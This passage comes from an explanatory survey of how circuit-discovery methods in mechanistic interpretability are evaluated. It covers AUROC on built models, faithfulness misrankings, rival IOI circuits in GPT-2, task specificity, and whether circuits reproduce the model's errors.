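| C | Yes | 0.4 |
| D | No | 0.3 |
| E | No | 0.1 |

There are six ways to pair a circuit edge with a non-circuit edge. Circuit edge A scores higher than all three non-circuit edges and circuit edge C scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a completely reversed ranking has 0, and random edge scores give 0.5 on average.

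A method with a high AUROC can still select a poor circuit when few edges belong to the true one. If 10 of 1,000 edges are in the true circuit and the AUROC is 0.95, each of those 10 ranks, on average, below about 5% of the 990 edges outside the circuit, or roughly 50. Most of the ten highest-scoring edges could then be outside the circuit.

The next table compares each method's AUROC on MIB's built model with its CMD (0 is best) on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The methods use counterfactual activations unless otherwise noted.

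| Method | AUROC, built model | CMD, GPT-2 IOI |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

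Exact patching has the best CMD and the worst AUROC. The two columns differ in both the model and the measure, so this doesn't prove that exact patching chose the wrong edges in GPT-2. But it does mean that excellent faithfulness on one model doesn't guarantee that a method will rank the right edges first in another. Other methods do poorly on CMD but well on AUROC. EAP with averages, for example, has a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 but the second-highest AUROC.

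An AUROC of 0.28 is odd because it is well below chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores contain information about the circuit but tend to rank its edges below the others. This could happen if many circuit edges received negative scores, which would put them below edges that do nothing.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching was weak. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge while all the others are intact. Gupta and colleagues' results give some support to the second reason. ACDC also patches edges exactly, but the edges it has removed stay removed while it tests the rest. On 16 InterpBench models, it did as well as EAP with integrated gradients and better than plain EAP. Those models didn't include the IOI one, so the comparison is indirect.

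The training controls whole components, but AUROC scores edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that keeping only the edges listed for an InterpBench circuit can remove signals that its components normally send. For one model, they had to expand 30 listed edges to 587 to reproduce what the built-in components do. They left out InterpBench's IOI model because they couldn't settle how to convert it. If MIB's similar model has the same problem, some edges counted as errors may carry real signals.

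### What one small model cannot settle

Random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 on MIB's model instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests how much chance can affect the results. If ten edges were in the circuit and many more were outside it, the AUROC of a random ranking would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap between EAP's 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs' 0.71, but it is a less likely explanation for the score of 0.28.

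Results also vary between models built with known circuits. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring parts of a graph, to recognise circuit edges in 25 such models. They tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, but the middle half of its scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. With that much variation, a method's score on one model is weak evidence of how well it would do on another.

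Adding more models is slow because the training often fails. Tan and colleagues tried to train 30 from Tracr programs, and only 8 passed their check that the model reproduces the program. Their results are also limited to purpose-built models. The network learned from such models, so it may have learned patterns specific to this kind of training that don't carry over to ordinary language models.

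### When faithfulness ranks the worse circuit higher

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues asked whether the worse of two circuits with the same number of components can score higher on faithfulness. Because the circuits are the same size, one cannot score higher just by keeping more of the model.

They scored each circuit in two ways, on separate sets of 100 prompts. Their faithfulness score F is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. F is the negative of the average divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better. Their measure of behaviour, Q, is usually the share of answers that match the full model's. For both, they replaced everything outside the circuit, but Q always used activations from other prompts, while F used those, averages or zeros.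 If B has the better behaviour and W the worse, a misranking is a pair for which

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The study covers 14 tasks. Ten come from InterpBench, with built-in circuits of 72 to 587 edges after conversion. The other four have circuits that earlier researchers had found in conventionally trained models:

- IOI, with 963 edges.
- Greater-Than, with 235 edges, where a sentence about something that lasted "from 1741 to 17" should continue with a number above 41. Q here is the share of completions that meet this condition.
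- Docstring, with 24 edges, which completes the documentation of a Python function.
- Acronym, with 8 attention heads, which predicts the letters of an acronym.

In the first experiment, which used no discovery method, Geng and colleagues took each known or published circuit and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. With activations from other prompts, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four conventional tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

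With zeros, the misranking rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower on average. When the researchers compared the published circuit with 30 versions in which half of it had been replaced, F misranked 26 of the 30 pairs. Zeros worked better than averages in comparisons with the published IOI circuit, where F misranked 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

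The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods, with 30 runs of each method on each task. Edge-SP (edge subnetwork probing) learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the percentage of pairs from the same method that F misranked.

| Method | Conventional models, other prompts | InterpBench, other prompts | Conventional models, zeros | InterpBench, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
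| EAP | 15.9 | 7.2 | 44.1 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 2.5 | 37.6 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 16.2 | 42.9 | 38.9 |

Most of the errors behind the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column are small. The median difference in Q across the 959 misranked pairs is 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs differ by 5 points or more. On IOI, where each circuit gives 300 test answers, 0.67 points is two answers, so another sample of prompts might reverse the order. EAP-IG has the highest rate partly because nearly all its circuits are good. On Greater-Than, for example, they average 99.7%, so F is ranking circuits that barely differ.

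Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference, and found similar misranking rates. In 144 comparisons in conventional models, about 1% of the total across all three kinds of ablation, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher even though it was worse by at least 5 points. These failures are more serious because a researcher who checked all three scores would have had no warning.

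### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. The replacements may disrupt one circuit less than another, even when the first doesn't describe the model more accurately. Context distortion resembles Li and Janson's spoofing, in which an ablation inserts false information.

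To test it, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. In 53 of them, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one was the built-in or published circuit. The two circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and F misranked them on both sets of prompts. They then kept the circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of the receiving components, ranging in size from 80% of them down to 5%. In 96 pairs, F ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts with at least one selection. Restoring the inputs to about 5% of the receiving components was enough in 60 pairs.

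This is good evidence that outside signals can change the ranking, but the 96% figure overstates how often they explain the error. Even if each selection had only a 5% chance of reversing a ranking by accident, at least one of 50 independent selections would reverse it in 92% of cases. The selections weren't independent, and a reversal had to hold on both sets of prompts, so the rate of accidental success is hard to estimate. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful one would be to restore signals in the same way for correctly ranked pairs and count how often the ranking becomes wrong.

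### Is the standard of better behaviour sound?

A larger problem is that Q is also measured under an ablation. A circuit with a high Q gives the full model's answers when the signals around it come from other prompts. If those signals distort F, they can also distort Q. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them. Their own results illustrate this, since the average EAP-IG circuit has a Q at least as high as the built-in circuit's on all ten InterpBench tasks.

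The dependence on ablation matters most for the Greater-Than result. F and Q agree much better when both use activations from other prompts than when F uses zeros and Q doesn't. Using the same ablation for both would improve agreement somewhat even if neither ablation were better. The jump to 53.4% shows that the two ablations favour different circuits, but the case against zeros needs other evidence, such as that zeros may never have occurred in training.

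Even when F and Q use the same ablation, they can rank circuits differently because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.40. One circuit gives 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives 0.49 and 0.51. Only the first gives the model's answer, so it scores better on Q. But its KL divergence is 0.56, compared with 0.02 for the second, so the second scores much better on F. This pair would count as a misranking, even though the second circuit is arguably the better copy of the model.

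The built-in circuits offer a check that depends less on Q. With activations from other prompts, Geng and colleagues made 1,769 comparisons between a built-in circuit and an altered version of it. F and Q ranked the two circuits differently in 50 of them (2.8%), and never when the difference in Q was 5 points or more. With zeros, F misranked 129 of 180 such comparisons on one task, and the circuit with the higher F was worse by 61 points on average in those cases. This failure may partly come from the constants that InterpBench's training allows outside the circuit. Faithfulness with activations from other prompts is therefore good at recognising a circuit known to be right, but much worse at choosing between two good candidates.

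### Whether built circuits are too simple

One objection to all these tests is that built circuits are simpler than learned ones. Each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with the prompts, notes the concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer to conventionally trained ones.

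Geng and colleagues' misranking rates seem to support the objection. With activations from other prompts, F misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits in conventional models but 8.7% in InterpBench models. Ties explain part of this gap, because two circuits with the same Q can't be misranked. In InterpBench, 38% of pairs are tied, often because both circuits match the model perfectly, compared with 15% in conventional models. Without ties, the rates are 21.3% for conventional models and 14.0% for InterpBench models. The tasks also differ, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to simplicity alone.

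Gupta and colleagues reply that simple models provide a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in a small model with one algorithm won't find one in a large language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly call success on compiled models a minimum bar. This is a reasonable defence of the tests, since it allows that a method that passes may still fail on something harder.

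The reply is too strong about methods that fail, because built models can be difficult in ways that ordinary ones are not. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their built models, possibly because they trained them until every swap gave the right answer. Small gradients could hurt plain EAP, which depends on a single gradient, but that would be weak evidence about how it would do on Llama. A failure on a built model needs an explanation before it counts against a method on other models.

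Small gradients can't explain the exact patching result, because the method doesn't use them. Distinguishing between the two reasons that Mueller and colleagues suggest would take little compute, because their model has only about 1,000 edges, compared with 32,000 in GPT-2 Small. They could patch every edge on many more examples. If the AUROC stayed near 0.28, a shortage of examples could not be the cause. They could then patch edges in groups to see whether the cause is testing them one at a time.

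## When several different circuits pass

In an ordinary language model, with no built-in circuit to check against, two searches for the same task can return different circuits that both pass the usual tests. Researchers disagree about what would make one correct. The table lists five standards, the evidence that would meet each, and what MIB's circuit track measures.

| Standard | Evidence that would meet it | MIB's circuit track |
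|---|---|---|
| The circuit is enough for the behaviour | The behaviour survives when everything else is ablated | CPR and CMD |
| The model needs the circuit | The behaviour collapses when only the circuit is ablated | No score |
| No other circuit would do | Searches that try to avoid the circuit fail or return to it | Only AUROC, on the built model |
| The circuit is specific to the task | Ablating it hurts this task much more than others | No score |
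| The circuit helps people change the behaviour | Changes made there work better than changes made elsewhere, including on new kinds of prompt | No score |

MIB's concept track comes closer to the last standard because it checks whether a swap changes the answer as predicted, but its test prompts are much like those used for training.

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit against the first two standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned similar requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. The paper applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into models did well, and those found in trained models met the requirements to varying degrees.

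### Listing every explanation of a small network

Even if a circuit passes all of these tests, a different circuit could pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in MLPs small enough to check every candidate. They trained these networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output.

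Researchers tried two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour. The first finds a circuit and then works out what it computes. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network, as MIB's concept track does. Neither gave a unique answer at any stage. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched it in more than one place. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

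Suppose, for example, that a network outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One hidden neuron is active when at least one input is true, another is active when both are, and the second cancels the first. If the network has a spare copy of each neuron, there are four ways to choose a working pair. A researcher can also interpret each pair in more than one way, taking activity in the second neuron to mean "both are true" or its inactivity to mean "at least one is false". These interpretations give different algorithms with different intermediate variables, and both predict every output.

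Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does or helps people control it. On that view, the last of the five standards matters more than the third.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found rival circuits in GPT-2. They used a learned mask to find an IOI circuit that works when every other edge carries zeros. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same edges again. The search minimised

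fidelity loss + sparsity loss + completeness loss + overlap loss

with an adjustable weight on each of the last three. The fidelity loss is low when the circuit gives the right answers, the sparsity loss when it has few edges, the completeness loss when the rest of the model can't do the task, and the overlap loss when the circuit avoids the edges of the first one.

The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both rank the correct name above the other on every test prompt. They share only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits had similarities between 5% and 11%.

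Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance and conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active when it runs normally. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges and the real ones share about twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing.

A bigger problem is that ablating the first circuit in the removal test reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one. The experiment shows that two very different sets of edges can each be sufficient for the task, but not that the model has two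 separate mechanisms.

The researchers also ran the search 20 times. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which would almost never happen with random circuits. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. When the researchers banned these three edges, the search found no circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, the search found good circuits without the three edges. So whether the three edges are indispensable depends on whether IOI counts as one task or two.

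The three-edge circuit also illustrates how sufficiency can mislead. Its edges run from the embeddings to the first MLP, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head suppresses the correct name. In the three-edge circuit it receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all positions about equally. The wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and the correct name once, so the head would suppress the wrong name more. If this explanation is right, the circuit finds the answer by counting names, using a head that works against the answer in the intact model.

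### Asking for more than the right answer

Some of these rival circuits pass because the test is so lenient. Chen and colleagues also tried edge pruning with two training goals on IOI. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.064 when the circuit only had to favour the correct answer, and 0.340 when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Many circuits still passed with the second goal, but they had much more in common.

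They argue that MIB assumes a single minimal circuit because it rewards small circuits that perform well. This isn't quite right, because CPR and CMD depend only on faithfulness and size, so two circuits with no edges in common can get the same score. The criticism is fairer for AUROC on the built model, which counts every edge outside the intended circuit as wrong.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a much stricter test, in which every step of an explanation has to match the network. The researcher divides both the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps, and supplies a way to translate between activations and the algorithm's variables. Four conditions must then hold on nearly all inputs:

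1. After any number of steps, the algorithm's variables match those read from the network.
2. Each step of the algorithm, starting from the values read from the network, gives the network's next values.
3. Replacing the first steps of the network with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

Errors can build up across steps, so testing each step separately is not enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues applied their conditions to the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A circuit that reaches the answer by a different route from the model should fail the conditions on intermediate values. The conditions are hard to apply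 because the researcher needs a complete algorithm, whereas a MIB submission only has to identify edges.

Another response is to accept that an algorithm has many implementations and ask whether two models share one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do this without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or the other model. If neither is consistently closer, the two models get a score near 1.

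The method worked well on 600 small transformers, each built to follow one of six known algorithms. Models that sorted a list scored 0.01 on average against models that counted its elements. On IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, researchers need a circuit for each model before they can make the variants, so the method can't determine which of several rival circuits is correct.

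### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuits can also differ because the researcher used different prompts. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each set. When they scored the edges by conductance instead of integrated gradients, the four circuits overlapped at least as much, and often more, so some of the instability comes from the scoring method rather than the model. Although the conductance circuits were often more repeatable, they were not consistently more faithful.

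Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. The researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which used many sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. IOI and Greater-Than circuits also varied with the sentence pattern, as did those in a Pythia model. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

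They considered whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, might use a single circuit for all phrasings, because their circuits are smaller. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different phrasings had an average similarity of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem.

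But low overlap is weak evidence that the model computes the answers differently, because each circuit could contain different edges from the same mechanism. A better test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and see whether it works on another.

### Why some prompts look badly explained

Researchers have to know what makes a score bad before they compare scores across prompts. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a 31-edge circuit had a faithfulness score 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit's score was about 80 away. Both circuits came from that same prompt, so averaging over unsuitable examples can't explain the result.

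The worst scores occurred on prompts where the model only slightly preferred the right answer. This is partly because the denominator is small and partly because of an effect the researchers call selective contribution scaling. When the model's preference is weaker, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, but the minor edges contribute only a little less. A small circuit leaves out the minor edges, so it misses a larger share of the total.

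The following invented figures show the effect on the logit difference.

| Prompt | Contribution of circuit edges | Contribution of other edges | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.90 |
| Weak preference | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Weak, with opposing edges | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

The circuit's faithfulness score is very poor on the last prompt, even though its error there is only 0.7 logits, compared with 1.0 on the first prompt. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the absolute error tended to be smaller on prompts with a weak preference.

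They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which is equivalent to how Wang and colleagues calculated the score for IOI. Prompts with weak preferences then count for less. But if the model uses a different mechanism on those prompts, the circuit's failure to capture it will barely affect the combined score.

### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They began with two different tasks, addition and entity binding, to see whether faithfulness would reveal a mixture of mechanisms. In entity binding, the model is given that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must output what box D contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept 5% of the edges.

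| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits barely work on each other's prompts, yet the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

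Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. They compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 Small, Llama and a Qwen model. The table shows how many pairs had circuits that worked on each other's prompts.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
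|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 7 pairs failed in both directions, and these are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also works for adding two, but not the reverse. One would expect this if adding three numbers needs everything that adding two does and more. Some of the failures may also be minor, because the researchers counted any loss of faithfulness larger than sampling noise as a failure. Others were large, as in Qwen, where a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that required the eighth.

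Overlap did not reliably predict whether circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

As a remedy, the researchers sort the prompts into groups with similar edge scores and find a circuit for each group. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two versions without using their labels. The new circuits clearly specialised in different versions in four of the seven, while a random split of the prompts produced a visible boundary in two. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. Grouping can therefore suggest where a task divides, but the researcher still has to test the division.

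### Different edges, same computation

Transfer tests can also show that different-looking circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to complete it with "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with words from all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

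Depending on the model, the average similarity between circuits was 0.39 to 0.79 for the same frequency band and 0.37 to 0.76 for different bands. The difference was small but statistically significant in every model, so the models might seem to copy rare and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one. Specialised edges would mainly have helped with words from their own band, but these improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models apparently use one mechanism for all the bands, and ACDC keeps a somewhat different selection of its edges each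 time.

In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits contain more edges. They also ran the tests on six small transformers known to use two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a difference in Pythia.

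The result depends on how one tests the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the circuit's edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. If the circuit contains 3 of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the source-level test also lets the head send its normal output along the other 97. Source-level testing raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could pass mainly because of connections the researcher had left out. MIB's edge count prevents this by counting a whole component as all its outgoing edges.

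In edge-level tests on the three largest models, circuits from EAP-IG, MIB's strongest baseline, recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. The researchers attribute EAP-IG's low scores to disconnected edges, which MIB's greedy search avoids. MIB also scores the logit difference instead of requiring the right word from the whole vocabulary, so EAP-IG's strong result on MIB and its weak result here can both be correct.

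### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and ARC. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of the model's attention heads and MLPs. They defined each task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of 1,000 prompts.

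They measured how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated that task's circuit, and subtracted the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy fell 60 points with the task's own circuit ablated and 20 points on average with the others, this specificity gap would be 40 points. The actual gap was 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for relevance patching, so ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own.

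The circuits varied little between prompts. With EAP-IG, the task circuit contained a median of 89% of the components selected for an individual prompt. But circuits for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56, mainly because they shared many MLPs. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up at least 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had a similarity of 0.23.

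Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite strengths. They were specific to a task, since ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. But the task circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, so the neurons vary too much between prompts to give a general account of the task.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rai and colleagues, whose addition circuit was useless for entity binding, but both can hold if different tasks use the same components and connect them differently. Rai and colleagues kept particular edges and tested what they could do, whereas Li and Subramani removed entire components, which disrupts everything that passes through them. A convincing test of specificity would remove only the circuit's edges and measure the damage to other tasks.

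Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found clearer specificity on tasks with a known structure. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs needed one rule, such as the proof of "p and q" from p and q, and others combined rules, such as the proof of "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined proofs contained components absent from the single-rule circuits. In a sparse model, ablating these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs and had little effect on single-rule proofs.

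In the same study, Sheng and Fu found that tied scores can inflate the measured overlap between circuits. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and a sparse one. The overlap was high, but many heads had tied scores and the software broke the ties the same way each time. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. If all 1,024 heads had equal scores, a fixed order would pick the same ten in both models and give a perfect overlap, while random choices would share about 0.1 heads on average.

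### Using a location to change the model

If an explanation only has to be useful, the natural test is whether knowing where a behaviour happens helps someone change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to factual knowledge. Researchers had been deciding which layers to edit using causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence, restores the activations at one place, and measures how far the correct answer recovers.

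Hase and colleagues edited MLP weights in different layers to replace one fact with another. The tracing results did not indicate which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

This doesn't mean causal tracing found the wrong place. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit to a layer that normally contributes little to a fact can still override the layers that supply it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

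Later work partly explained the mismatch. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also from 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that changing an activation along one direction can alter the answer through a normally inactive pathway, and they linked this effect to a common form of fact editing. Similarly, with the false carry in Llama, an intervention produced the predicted answer without using the model's own procedure.

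Guo, Syed and colleagues had more success with localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They compared components chosen for their effect on the output with components that an analysis of the mechanism had linked to looking up facts. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question changed format, and they made it harder to retrain the model to recover the old information. Localisation can therefore help with editing, but a high faithfulness score alone may not identify the best components to edit.

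Another risk is that circuits vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues took two subject-verb agreement prompts, one beginning "The senators like to watch" and the other "The teachers the parent", and swapped their circuits. On the second prompt, GPT-2 gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. This difference was 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the other prompt's circuit, which therefore favoured the wrong forms. The swap worked much better in the other direction, where the difference fell only from 0.35 to 0.26. One pair of prompts can't show how often such reversals happen, but it does show that anyone who plans to change a model through a circuit needs to test the change on sentence patterns that weren't used to find the circuit.

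## Whether a circuit must explain the model's mistakes

Most evidence for circuits comes from prompts the model answers correctly. Researchers choose tasks that the model does well, and MIB's concept track discards the prompts the model gets wrong. But the same weights also produce the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it scored the wrong name higher than the right one. A circuit that scores the right name higher on those prompts does the task better than the model, so it doesn't fully describe the model.

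Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. "These heads help GPT-2 Small pick the right name" is about doing the task well, so it can be true even if the circuit leaves out whatever causes the errors. "This is how GPT-2 Small chooses between the names" covers everything the model does on these prompts, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for the first kind of claim and CMD for the second.

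CMD can still miss mistakes because it uses average logit differences. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and −1.0 on another, which it gets wrong. A circuit with differences of 2.0 and 1.0 on the same prompts has the same average, 1.5, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it gets the second prompt right. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) illustrates how far individual cases can be from the average. Across a million sampled pairs of prompts, the worst mismatches between model and circuit on IOI and Docstring were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

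### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues measure how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, with separate percentages for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. To match an error, the circuit has to choose the same wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head IOI circuit and circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning. The three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's output distribution, so they didn't favour right answers as such. The tests also included the Docstring task, in which a small four-layer model chooses among 14 argument names and is wrong on 35% of prompts. The table shows the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit.

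| Task and circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, edge pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness close to 1 but gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. A single agreement figure would hide this because errors make up only 0.884% of the prompts:

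0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% = 98.8%

A circuit that always chose the right name would match none of the errors and still score 99.1%, slightly more than the real circuit.

The same problem affects the measure of behaviour that Geng and colleagues used to test faithfulness. At the error rate above, the model would make about one mistake on their 100 IOI test prompts.

The 26-head circuit captures something about the model's errors, since it chooses the wrong name on 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong, compared with 0.5% of those the model gets right. When activations from individual three-name sentences replace the averages, the circuit matches 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on right answers falls to 91.2%. Part of this gain may come from the circuit becoming less reliable, because guessing between two names would match half of the errors. Under the same ablation, the EAP-IG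 circuit matches 51.4% of errors and 97.8% of right answers. This is more convincing, but that circuit contains about a fifth of the model's edges.

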